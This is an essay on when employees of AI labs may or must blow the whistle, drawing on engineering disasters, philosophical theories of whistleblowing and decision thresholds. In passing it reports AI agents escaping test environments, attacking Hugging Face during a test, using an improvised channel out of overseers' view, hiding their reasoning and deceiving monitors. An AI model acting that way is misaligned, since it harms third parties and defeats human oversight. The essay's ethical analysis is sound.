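William LeMessurier had an unusual advantage because the mistake was his own and people listened to him. He was the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan that opened in 1977. It stood on four huge columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners, which left room for a church beneath one corner. In 1978, after a student asked about the columns, he recalculated how the frame would handle diagonal winds. New York's building code required engineers to consider only winds blowing straight at a face.

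He found that diagonal winds increased the load on some of the braces by 40 percent. The extra load alone might have been tolerable, but he had recently learned that the builders had bolted the joints in the braces instead of welding them, a cheaper method that his own office had approved. He estimated that about once every sixteen years, New York would have a storm strong enough to bring down the tower if a power cut disabled the device that steadied it.

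LeMessurier expected lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace, and he considered saying nothing. Instead he told the architect and then Citicorp's executives, who accepted his advice. From August 1978 welders worked at night, covering the joints with steel plates. City officials and the Red Cross drew up an evacuation plan. A hurricane approached in early September but turned out to sea. His insurers paid Citicorp $2 million, and he kept his career.

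Hardly anyone who worked in the tower or lived nearby knew about the danger. Citicorp described the work to the press as a precaution, and a strike had closed New York's main newspapers. The public found out only in 1995, when the journalist Joe Morgenstern told the story in the *New Yorker*. LeMessurier became a hero of engineering ethics, but Eugene Kremer, a professor of architecture, later criticised him for the secrecy. Tenants had no chance to decide whether to stay, and other engineers went seventeen years without an important lesson about diagonal winds.

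The secrecy is easier to defend for the period when repairs were under way. The people who could fix the building knew everything and were fixing it quickly, and weather forecasts would probably have given the city time to evacuate. None of this justifies the continued silence once the tower was safe.

### The 737 MAX: the right alarm about the wrong fault

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was pointing too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two.

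In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email, which a congressional committee later made public, whether MCAS left the plane vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The email was more a good question than a warning. Engineers on a large project ask hundreds of such questions, and most turn out to have satisfactory answers.

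In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the plane, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers, late parts and growing quality problems were making production unsafe. He recommended shutting down the line. Boeing kept it running, and he retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. The second crash came a few weeks after his letter to the board. He testified to Congress in December 2019.

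Pierson had seen the factory conditions himself, so his evidence about them was strong, but he had much less evidence that they would cause a crash. Ethiopia's investigators later blamed electrical faults from the factory for the false sensor reading in the second accident, but the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. Halting production for a month to let the workers rest would not have changed the software. Pierson may have been right that Boeing was putting speed before safety but still missed the flaw that mattered most.

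Another engineer, Curtis Ewbank, filed an internal complaint after the second crash. He alleged that managers had rejected a system that might have detected the false readings, partly because of its cost. Regulators around the world had grounded the plane by then. American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors.

### The warnings nobody remembers

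The five cases are a biased sample. Writers on engineering ethics chose them because the danger was real, or at least because everyone believed it was, and left out engineers who warned of disasters that did not happen.

Research on whistleblowers has the same problem. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases and only people whose reports succeeded. Reports that achieved nothing, and wrongdoing that nobody reported, often never become public. To compensate, Beri and Baker recorded the unsuccessful attempts that many of their whistleblowers made first and looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet. Neither step measures how often a sincere warning is mistaken.

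Suppose a hundred engineers each warn of a disaster, and each correctly puts the chance at one in ten. All of them are equally justified in warning, but only about ten will see the disaster happen. Those ten will become case studies, and the other ninety will be remembered by their colleagues as alarmists. Someone who reads only the case studies will conclude that such warnings are nearly always right and that managers are foolish to ignore them, while a manager who has met only the other ninety engineers will conclude the opposite.

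The Citicorp repairs may have been less urgent than everyone thought. In 2019, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology modelled the tower again with modern methods and found diagonal winds less dangerous than LeMessurier had believed. Even if they are right, he was right to speak up, because he could only act on the calculations he had.

The evidence also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. The comparison of all 24 shuttle flights is easy to make now that everyone knows to look at temperature. In January 1986, the O-rings were one of many problems NASA was tracking.

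### How AI work differs

The five engineering cases have features that many concerns about AI lack.

| Case | Measurable defect | Agreed standard | Authority able to stop the work | Datable event to prevent | Identifiable victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Failure rate of the train control | Contract requirements and ordinary engineering practice | BART's board | Start of passenger service | Passengers |
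| DC-10 | Door that could look locked when it was not; floor without adequate vents | Aviation safety rules | FAA | None; some flight over twenty years | Passengers and crew |
| Challenger | Damaged O-rings | The design's rule against erosion | NASA | Launch on January 28, 1986 | Seven astronauts |
| Citicorp | Bolted joints too weak for diagonal winds | Building code, which left out diagonal winds | Citicorp and the city | Next severe storm | Tenants and neighbours |
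| 737 MAX | Reliance on one sensor; factory quality problems | Aviation safety rules | FAA and foreign regulators | None before the first crash | Passengers and crew |

AI employees can count how often a model leaves its test environment or deceives the people monitoring it. But they usually can't point to the part of the model that produced the bad behaviour, as Boisjoly's colleagues could with a scorched O-ring. It is also harder to tell whether a repair has worked. If the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources said, a drop in recorded deception could mean that the model has become more honest or better at hiding its deception.

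An agreed standard would help, but engineers who had standards still met dangers that the standards did not cover. New York's building code left out the winds that worried LeMessurier, and NASA's engineers drifted away from their own design rule one flight at a time. An AI lab could drift in the same way. The pattern Vaughan described took years to develop, so the June 2026 decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the evaluation continue does not fit it on its own. It would become part of such a pattern if each episode made the next one seem more ordinary.

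The largest practical difference is that AI has no equivalent of the FAA. After the Windsor accident, the FAA could have ordered every airline to repair its DC-10s, but chose not to. No American agency has comparable experience of halting the training of a dangerous model. A state attorney general can subpoena OpenAI for documents, as Alabama's did, but a subpoena does not stop a training run. The attack on Hugging Face otherwise resembles the Windsor accident, since both exposed a serious fault without killing anyone and left the company responsible for most of the repairs. An AI employee who doubts the repairs, as Applegate did, has fewer places to take her doubts, so she may have more reason to go to the board or the public.

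The timing is also less clear for AI employees. Thiokol's engineers knew when the shuttle would launch and had until then to prevent it. The release of an AI model is a similar event, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an employee who waited for a release date to object would have been too late. The deadline may instead be the start of a test or training run, which outsiders seldom know in advance.

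An engineer can sometimes warn the people in danger directly. Engineers could have told the seven Challenger astronauts about the O-rings, and the astronauts could have refused to board. LeMessurier could have written to the building's tenants. But OpenAI's employees could not have known in late May which company their agents would break into, and Hugging Face's staff had no reason to expect an attack from them. Some AI employees fear a disaster that would affect everyone, so for them, warning the people at risk would mean warning the public.

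## When warning is permitted and when it is required

The philosopher Richard De George set separate conditions for when employees may warn the public and when they must. He proposed them in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Much of the later writing on whistleblowing builds on his conditions or tries to replace them.

### De George's five conditions

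Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces De George's proposal, a rule of thumb for engineers and other employees of large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns
3. their immediate superiors have not satisfied them, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors

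They have a duty to go public if, in addition:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong
5. there is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm

Requiring internal reports first gives the company a chance to fix the problem, or to show that there isn't one, before its reputation suffers. Requiring documents and a good prospect of success mostly protects the employee, who doesn't have to risk her career over a suspicion she can't support or a warning that nobody will act on.

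A strict reading of the rule would have forbidden Boisjoly to go public on the night before the Challenger launch unless he had first appealed to Thiokol's board. Under the less strict wording in TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, an employee need only use as many internal procedures as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. She has a duty to warn only if she has good reason to believe that her warning will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice.

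Even so, De George demands less of engineers than NSPE's Board of Ethical Review did. Applegate had strong evidence about the DC-10's cargo door, but the FAA had already chosen not to order repairs, so he had little reason to think a public warning would save anyone. By De George's rule, he probably had no duty to go public, even if Convair's board had turned him away. In its transit opinion, NSPE's Board did not make the engineer's duty to go outside the company depend on whether anyone was likely to listen. The two standards differ partly because telling an authority is a smaller step than telling a newspaper.

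### Davis's three paradoxes

The philosopher Michael Davis calls De George's view the standard theory. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that it has so many exceptions that it fails as a rule, and that it conflicts with what we know about actual whistleblowers in three ways, which he calls paradoxes.

The paradox of burden concerns the sacrifices that whistleblowers make. The standard theory rests on a principle that Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes as a duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can do so with little sacrifice. But whistleblowers often lose their jobs, and some go to prison. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) gives this harsh treatment as a reason why people hesitate to call whistleblowing obligatory at all. If the duty exists only when warning requires little sacrifice, hardly any of the famous whistleblowers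 had a duty to warn.

The paradox of missing harm is that some whistleblowers had no harm left to prevent. When Boisjoly testified to the Rogers Commission, the Challenger crew were already dead. He could still prevent a false record of how they had died, but Davis thinks that calling a false record a "harm" makes the word mean little more than "moral wrong".

Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, which is known as the paradox of failure. For example, the BART engineers lost their jobs after giving their warning, and a train still overran a station. An employee who knows this will rarely have strong evidence that her own warning will succeed.

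Defenders of the standard theory can answer all three objections. A whistleblower who ruined her career may have done more than her duty, in which case the theory is right not to demand it of everyone. Boisjoly's testimony could help prevent another accident, because NASA meant to fly the shuttle again. Even if most warnings fail, an employee who has a decisive document and an official ready to act on it can reasonably expect hers to succeed.

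These answers are fairly good, but they don't cover a company that lies about the safety of a product that turns out to be harmless. An employee who knows about the lie can't point to a serious harm, so she doesn't meet even De George's conditions for when warning is permitted.

Davis also thinks the standard theory has trouble explaining how a warning can be permissible without being required. If an employee has met De George's first three conditions but has no convincing evidence and no real hope of success, it isn't obvious why she should be permitted to go public and damage her colleagues' reputations. The best reply is that her evidence may be good enough to deserve a hearing without convincing everyone, and that a modest chance of success may be worth taking. But then De George should have required *some* evidence and *some* chance of success before permitting a warning.

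### A duty that comes from taking part

Davis's own theory starts from complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. He holds that an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suitable who acts for it, when:

1. what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation
2. she belongs to it voluntarily
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing
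4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not speak publicly
5. she is justified in believing both of these things
6. both beliefs are true

The word "legitimate" excludes criminal gangs, whose members have more basic duties, such as leaving the gang. The requirement of truth means that an employee who makes a reasonable mistake has an excuse for speaking but had no duty to speak. This may be correct, but it can't guide her when she is deciding whether to speak, because she can't tell a justified true belief from a justified false one.

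The list doesn't include harm, the burden on the employee or the chance of success. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis tracing the obligation to complicity rather than to any ability to prevent harm. This removes the three paradoxes. An accountant who has been falsifying his employer's books has to stop even if he loses his job for it, because people may have to give up a good deal to avoid doing wrong. Serious wrongdoing is enough to create the duty, whether or not anyone gets hurt. And an employee who speaks up ends her own part in the wrong even if nobody listens. On this theory, Boisjoly had to testify candidly because his silence would have made his work at Thiokol part of a misleading account. Boot (2019) discusses a complicity-based duty for civil servants who know about government wrongdoing in *Obligatory whistleblowing*.

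Davis doesn't require an employee to report internally first, but his conditions often lead her to do so. If telling her manager would stop the wrong, her work will not contribute to it, and she doesn't need to go public.

The phrase "more or less directly" is a problem for Davis's theory. A researcher who trains a dangerous model contributes to it, and so in some way do the people who recruit her, pay her and clean her office. Davis needs a cutoff somewhere between the researcher and the cleaner, but any cutoff will seem arbitrary to the people who only just fall within it.

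A deeper complaint is that Davis focuses too much on keeping the employee free of blame. If the reason to warn people is that they are in danger, it shouldn't matter who put them there. But under ordinary morality, people who create a danger have a greater duty to act than bystanders do. Bystanders still have some duty, though, and Davis's theory doesn't define it.

An employee also can't always escape complicity by resigning. She contributes nothing if she resigns before the work starts, but once she has helped to train the model, she can't remove her work from it, and the company will keep using the model after she leaves.

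### Loyalty, roles and secrets

In *Secrets* (1983), Sissela Bok explains why even people who think a whistleblower is right may feel uneasy about what she has done. As Delmas (2015) summarises it in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Bok treats whistleblowing as a form of dissent that also involves an accusation and a breach of loyalty to colleagues. For Bok, each of these creates a responsibility. As a dissenter, the whistleblower should get her facts right and make sure that they matter to the public. Because she is breaking with colleagues, she should try to settle the matter with them first. Because she accuses particular people, she owes them fairness, which usually means accusing them openly so that they can reply.

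Bok also thinks the threat must be present or close at hand. Passengers need to hear about defects in a transit system they are about to use, but possible faults in a system still being designed are not yet a matter for whistleblowing. By this standard, an AI employee blows the whistle if she reveals that her lab has skipped a test of a model due for release next week. A colleague who publicly worries about what AI may do in ten years is taking part in a debate, and he needs much less justification because he accuses nobody in particular and reveals nothing private.

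Delmas, writing about loyalty to a country, doubts that disloyalty alone can make an act wrong. If two people do the same thing, one from loyalty and the other from resentment, it would be strange to condemn only one of the acts. We should ask what the act does to others. The same seems true of disloyalty to a company, which has a weaker claim to anyone's loyalty than a country has.

Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* describes Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola's view that an organisation is a system of connected roles, in which people can do their own jobs properly only if others do theirs. On this view, one person's wrongdoing is a failure of the whole organisation, and reporting it is how the organisation corrects itself. They therefore think it is a mistake to start an account of whistleblowing with a lone dissenter. For some employees, such as internal investigators, reporting is part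 of the job, and they think the organisation should in turn set up regular channels for it.

This account fits much of what happens inside AI labs. Making sure that the OpenAI leaders who handled the July 5 incident knew about the agents' improvised channel didn't require heroism, only that somebody pass the information on. The account is less helpful once leaders know about a problem and decide to carry on. Jing objects that it assumes an organisation that is already open and accountable, where wrongdoing is an occasional lapse. In an intelligence agency, where secrecy is part of the work and wrongdoing may be systematic, employees can't count on the organisation to correct itself. AI labs lie somewhere between the two, since they disclose some problems and keep others to themselves.

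Delmas writes mainly about employees who disclose classified government documents without permission. She thinks this is ordinarily wrong in a democracy, because the people have collectively decided who controls such secrets and leakers override that decision. It may still be justified if it meets three conditions. The documents must reveal serious wrongdoing, or programmes and policies that the public ought to know about and debate. Leakers should generally have tried lawful means first, unless they have reason to think those means would be useless. They must also take serious precautions against harm, for instance by editing the documents and choosing carefully who receives them.

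The case of Thomas Drake, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), shows why the exception for useless channels is important. Drake complained about the agency's domestic surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and congressional committees, and later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, but they dropped those charges just before his trial. Delmas argues that what happened to Drake and three other NSA employees gave Edward Snowden solid reasons not to try the same channels before he leaked documents in 2013.

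Voters have not entrusted AI labs with their secrets, so Delmas's reason for respecting a democratic state's secrets does not apply to them. Labs have other reasons for secrecy, including their employees' promises and the danger of helping attackers. But her first condition suggests that the public may need to know about a policy even if nobody has done wrong, a point De George and Davis both miss. The employees who told Mills about powerful unreleased models were describing such a case. It is harder to show that the public has a right to this knowledge from a private company than from its own government, but the argument grows stronger as the company's decisions affect more people who have no say in them.

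### An argument from rescue

De George's theory rests on a duty to rescue. In Peter Singer's standard example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. *The Ethical Investor* (1972), by John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, applied a similar idea to companies and their shareholders. They held that a duty to help becomes stronger with the victim's need, the helper's closeness and ability, and the lack of anyone else who will step in. Closeness here depends mostly on knowledge, so an AI employee can be close to strangers on another continent if she knows about a danger they cannot see.

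The following argument for a duty to warn the public does not depend on any code or on the employee's having built the model:

1. The employee knows of a grave risk to other people.
2. They have not consented to it.
3. She can reduce it by warning the public.
4. The cost to her is proportionate to the good she can expect to do.
5. No less harmful way of reducing the risk remains.

If anyone in such a position must act, she has a duty to warn. Each of the five premises is open to challenge.

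Employees seldom know that a model is dangerous. Equally competent colleagues may read the same transcripts and disagree, and an employee who mistakes her fear for knowledge can do a lot of damage. She can still know that a risk exists, because a risk is only a chance of harm. If a model has twice left its test environment and nobody can explain how, she knows enough to say that outsiders face some risk. It is harder to settle whether that risk is grave and how sure of that she must be.

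The companies could reply that the public has consented. Many millions of people choose to use AI models, and voters have elected governments that know AI is risky and have so far regulated it lightly. Carmakers also sell new cars without asking every pedestrian for approval. This is a good answer to an employee who only thinks her government regulates AI too lightly. It fails when the company has concealed the particular danger, because people can't consent to a risk they don't know about. Customers also can't consent on behalf of others, such as Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

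Davis's paradox of failure is an objection to the claim that a warning will reduce the risk, but reducing a risk is easier than preventing a disaster for certain. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that would kill 1,000 people, or ten expected deaths. If a warning has a one in fifty chance of getting the fault fixed, it saves 0.2 lives on average. De George would find no duty to warn here, because there is no strong evidence that the warning will work, even though its expected benefit is not negligible.

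This arithmetic needs care when the feared disaster is human extinction, because the stakes are so large that even tiny chances of success can seem to justify almost any warning, and nobody can measure chances that small. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting it come to 8,000 lives saved on average. A warning might just as easily make matters worse, for instance by leading a careful lab to fall behind a careless one. An employee therefore needs to be able to say specifically how her warning would help. For example, a regulator could delay the release, or the company would repair the fault once customers knew about it.

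The paradox of burden applies to the premise about cost. A proportionate cost need not be small, and people may have to give up more than a set of clothes when many lives are in danger. How much more is probably the most disputed question in the argument. An employee can avoid some of the cost if a confidential report would do as much good as a signed article. An employer's threat to dismiss anyone who speaks up may excuse her silence, but it doesn't give the employer a right to that silence.

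Companies' strongest objection is to the last premise. There is nearly always another colleague, committee or board member to try, and an employee who goes outside too early takes away the company's chance to fix the problem. She may also lead it to share less with its staff, so that fewer people notice the next danger. These are strong reasons to start inside, but they weaken with each person who hears the concern and does nothing, and weaken further if the danger will arrive before the next committee meets. An employee does not have to try channels that she has good reason to think useless, because otherwise a company could keep her quiet indefinitely by creating new ones.

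So the argument establishes a duty to warn in some cases, but fewer than its supporters may hope. In most cases the employee can still take a less harmful step, and has a duty to do that instead.

### A shortened safety test

In one hypothetical case, an AI lab has promised in a published policy to spend four weeks testing whether each new model can break into computer networks. After a competitor announces a release date, managers cut the test to one week. The evaluator who runs the test found nothing alarming in that week, but she had scheduled the hardest tasks for the last two of the original four weeks. The lab plans to publish a safety report that includes her results and states that the model has completed the required testing. She has objected to her manager, the safety committee and the board. They replied that earlier models had passed the full test without trouble and that the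 lab would monitor the new one closely after its release.

Under De George's conditions, she first has to show that the product will do serious harm. She can't, because she knows only that nobody has checked whether it will. On a more sensible reading, which requires only a substantial risk, she may go public because she has already raised the matter with the board.

She probably has no duty to warn. Her emails and schedules prove that the lab cut the test. In the version that Lee reproduces, she needs evidence that the company's policy is wrong, and the broken promise might be enough. In the TU Delft version, she needs evidence that her view of the *threat* is correct, and she doesn't have it because the lab cancelled the tasks that would have provided it. A lab could therefore free its employees from a duty to warn by not looking for dangers, which is a serious weakness in this version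 of the theory. Her chances of success are better than most whistleblowers', since the lab could fix the problem with three more weeks of testing. But if it releases the model next week, the public may not have time to react.

On Davis's theory, she has a duty to speak. Shortening the test may not be serious wrongdoing in itself, because managers have to decide how long testing should take and reasonable people could agree with this decision. Falsely telling the public that the model has completed testing is much harder to defend. She knows about the false statement from her job, which she took voluntarily, and the lab is using her results to make it believable. If she helped write the statement, she would be committing the wrong herself, not just contributing to it. She has to correct it even if the model turns out to be harmless, nobody pays attention and she loses her job.

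She could correct it by telling the public, or an official who acts on the public's behalf, that the test lasted one week. She wouldn't need to reveal the tasks or the model's answers.

Now suppose the lab agrees to change the wording and states that it tested the model for only one week. Under Davis's account, the evaluator probably no longer has a duty to warn, because the lab is no longer deceiving anyone. De George's concern remains, because the model is just as risky as before. But the public now knows about the shorter test, so the evaluator has less to add.

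The theories also differ if the evaluator did no work on the model. Suppose she tests the lab's older products and learned about the change from a shared calendar. De George's conditions apply to her as before, once she has taken the matter to the board herself. Davis's conditions no longer apply, because her work contributes nothing to the false report. On Ceva and Bocchiola's account, she should still report the problem inside the lab because she belongs to the organisation whose safeguards have failed. The argument from rescue applies to her less strongly, because the colleague who ran the test knows more and is better placed to speak.

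This second evaluator should at least raise the matter inside the lab, as should the employee who maintains the billing software and hears about the two escapes over lunch. But she may stop sooner than the colleague who ran the test. If that colleague stays silent, she might be the only other person who can tell anyone that the test was cut short, and then she has a stronger reason to go further.

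## How sure an employee must be

The evaluator whose lab cut its safety test short could prove that it had done so, but not that the model was dangerous. De George demands documents that would convince an impartial observer. This standard suits past wrongs, since an accountant can copy a false ledger, but no such record exists for a harm that hasn't happened yet. Conclusive proof that a model will do serious harm comes only when the harm occurs, which is too late to warn anyone.

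An employee should be much surer of what she has seen than of what it may lead to. Before she says that a model twice left its test environment, she should check the logs, since a mistake about that is easy to avoid. She can only forecast whether a third escape would hurt anyone, so she has to ask how probable the harm must be before she should speak.

### A threshold for warning

Suppose she must either warn or stay silent, and a warning always averts the danger if it is real. Let p be the probability that it is real. Count the harm of a false alarm as one unit and the harm of a missed danger as k units. If she stays silent, the expected harm is p × k. If she warns, it is 1 − p, because the warning does harm only if she is mistaken. Warning is better when pk is greater than 1 − p, which is the same as:

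p > 1/(1 + k)

If missing the danger would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an employee should warn once the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. Someone who requires the danger to be more likely than not treats a false alarm as at least as bad as a disaster that a warning could have prevented.

How sure an employee must be before acting depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. A mistaken email to the security team wastes an hour of somebody's time. A real danger might easily be a thousand times as bad, so she should send the email even if she thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that the danger is real. A mistaken newspaper story does far more damage, so she needs better evidence before going to the press.

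The formula leaves out several things, most of which raise the threshold. One is that the warning may change nothing. If it has a probability q of averting a real danger, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + qk). With k at 20 and a one in ten chance of success, she should warn the public only if she thinks the danger is at least 33 percent likely. If nobody will act on the warning, she has no reason to give it, however likely the danger is.

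Correct warnings can also harm colleagues, who may lose their jobs or savings. If a warning does one unit of harm whether or not the employee is right, the threshold in the same example rises to 50 percent. She may reasonably give some of these losses less weight, since her colleagues have no right to profits that depend on endangering strangers. But falsely accusing a particular manager wrongs him in a way that frightening the public for a week does not, so she needs better evidence to accuse someone than to warn of a danger.

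False alarms also damage an employee's credibility. If she warns whenever the probability just passes 5 percent, she will be wrong about nineteen times in twenty, and people will soon stop listening to her and perhaps to her colleagues too. She can limit the damage by stating her probability. If she says there is a one in ten chance of a serious accident and none occurs, she hasn't been shown to be wrong.

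### Reasonable belief

Whistleblower laws generally require a reasonable belief rather than a numerical level of certainty. The American law for federal employees protects disclosures that they reasonably believe show, among other things, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Courts ask whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out. British law also requires a reasonable belief, but a worker who goes to a regulator or the press, rather than to his employer, must in addition reasonably believe that his allegation is substantially true.

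This standard is morally better than De George's because it requires only evidence that *could* persuade a fair-minded person, while his requires evidence that *would*. It also gives an employee more guidance than Davis's requirement that her belief be true, which she can't check. The standard still requires her to find out what she easily can. If the security team had already fixed the problem, and she could easily have learned this by asking but didn't, her belief that the danger continues isn't reasonable.

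However, an employee can reasonably believe that a danger is unlikely. She may have excellent grounds for thinking that a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident. The legal standard then helps her little, because it is unclear whether a 10 percent chance makes a danger "substantial", and she still has to compare the harm of warning with the harm of silence.

### When colleagues disagree

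Suppose ten researchers have read the same transcripts. One thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and the other nine think the chance is 1 percent. If the first researcher has no reason to think she is a better judge than the others, she should give their views serious weight. The average of the ten estimates is 2.9 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold.

But if the other nine each put the chance at 5 percent, the average is 6.5 percent, which is above the threshold. All ten then think the model is probably safe, yet they still have reason to warn someone. A colleague who tells her it is "probably fine" may mean he is 90 percent sure, so she should ask him for a number before she counts him as disagreeing.

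She should also ask how her colleagues reached their views. If nine people have adopted the opinion of one respected team leader, she should count them as one contrary judgement. Agreement between people who usually disagree is much better evidence. A lab's staff are also an unrepresentative sample of competent judges, because some people who thought the work too dangerous never applied and others have left. A safety team may be unrepresentative in the opposite direction.

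### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten insiders have the same secret test results, and each could send them to a newspaper. Publication would do more harm than good, but none of them can be sure of that. If each acts on her own judgement, the results will come out if even one of them is badly mistaken. When many well-meaning people can each do something alone, it will happen more often than is good for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

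In their model, each person estimates an action's true value, which is negative if the action is harmful, with some random error. Suppose the true value of disclosing is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has just under a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking disclosure is good. If ten insiders judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the power of ten, or about 18 percent, so the chance that at least one discloses is about 82 percent. With only four insiders, that chance is about half.

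Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average of the ten estimates is probably close to the truth, but the most favourable estimate determines what happens. In an auction, the winner often pays too much for the same reason.

The figure of 82 percent depends on the ten people making their mistakes independently. Colleagues at an AI lab share data and talk to each other, so their errors will tend to coincide. If they all made the same error, the chance of a harmful disclosure would fall back to 16 percent. The figure for a real lab is probably between the two.

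The curse also matters less when someone else will check the decision. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Reporting to a safety committee or a regulator is similar, but if an employee posts secret files online, nobody can stop them from spreading. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

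He also applies the argument to large technology companies deciding whether to launch a product. If several AI labs could each release a dangerous kind of model, the most optimistic lab would decide for everyone. So an executive who tells employees to distrust judgements they make alone also has reason to distrust his own decision to launch.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this situation first share their evidence and reasoning. AI employees can do this without leaking anything by talking to colleagues who already have access to the secret. If an employee can't consult the others, she should ask what disclosure would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because only then does her own decision make a difference. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, a person who is the only one able to act should do so if she estimates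 the action's value to be above zero. If four people could act, each should do so only if her estimate is above 1.

Another remedy is for the group to vote, or for each member to imagine how a vote would go, and for everyone to follow the result while remaining free to disagree with it. But the officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published.

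The same difficulty arises in an AI lab, where many voters own shares in the company and the people at risk have no vote. An employee could instead give the evidence confidentially to an official and let that official decide what the public should know. The official may be a better judge than the most alarmed researcher or a majority of shareholders.

### The bias towards silence

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. Suppose a safety team will publish a warning only if all ten members agree, so the most cautious member decides. If the warning would do good and each member independently has a 16 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the team has about an 82 percent chance of staying silent.

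Even when nobody can veto a warning, it may go ungiven because each person waits for someone else to take the risk. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose one warning is enough, and giving it would harm an insider half as much as everyone's silence would. An insider who alone knows of the danger will speak. If two people know and each allows for the other's calculation, in the standard solution each stays silent half the time, so there is a 25 percent chance that neither speaks. If ten people know, each stays silent about 93 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody speaks rises to about 46 percent.

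*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, lists further pressures against acting alone, such as loyalty to friends and the loss of promotions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas conceded that removing the curse while such pressures remain could make things worse.

These pressures are strong in AI labs, where employees have valuable shares and have seen colleagues lose their jobs. So an employee shouldn't wait for most of her colleagues to agree before reporting a concern internally or giving a public warning that reveals no secrets. She has much more reason to seek agreement before disclosing secrets, especially technical details that could help attackers.

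### Two dozen anonymous sources

Anonymous warnings are especially hard for outsiders to assess. On November 24, 2026, Axios published Mills's article on alarm about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some employees feared executives would put profits before safety.

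Both companies replied that they might slow down. Anthropic's spokesperson added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither company denied in its reply that the models are hard to control. IBTimes UK noted that the article included no response from executives to the charge about profits.

Readers can check some of this against public statements. OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face. Hubinger wrote under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Two days before the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text. He linked recent progress on this measure to "transformative capabilities"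 in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics.

Pachocki also expected that the main current methods of checking whether models behave as intended would get worse, and that models would become more aware of when they are being tested. He proposed that AI labs agree to limit development until they can monitor their models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes this passage and objects that the measure isn't directly comparable between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models divide text into smaller pieces. But the passage makes the sources' claim about monitoring more believable, because it comes from a senior executive with little to gain by exaggerating the problem.

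Anthropic's share prospectus also lists "existential risks to humanity" as a risk to its business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. This is weaker evidence, because companies list remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The article is good evidence that some well-informed people are alarmed, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Readers can't check how widespread the alarm is. In a workforce of 5,000, two dozen people would be about 0.5%, and some of Mills's sources may not have been employees. Worried people are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources saw the tests themselves and how many heard about them from the same colleague.

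The evidence may still be enough to justify an official investigation. A reader who sees only a 10 percent chance that the companies can't control their models should want somebody with access to look, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with a missed danger. The same evidence would not justify publishing the models' training methods.

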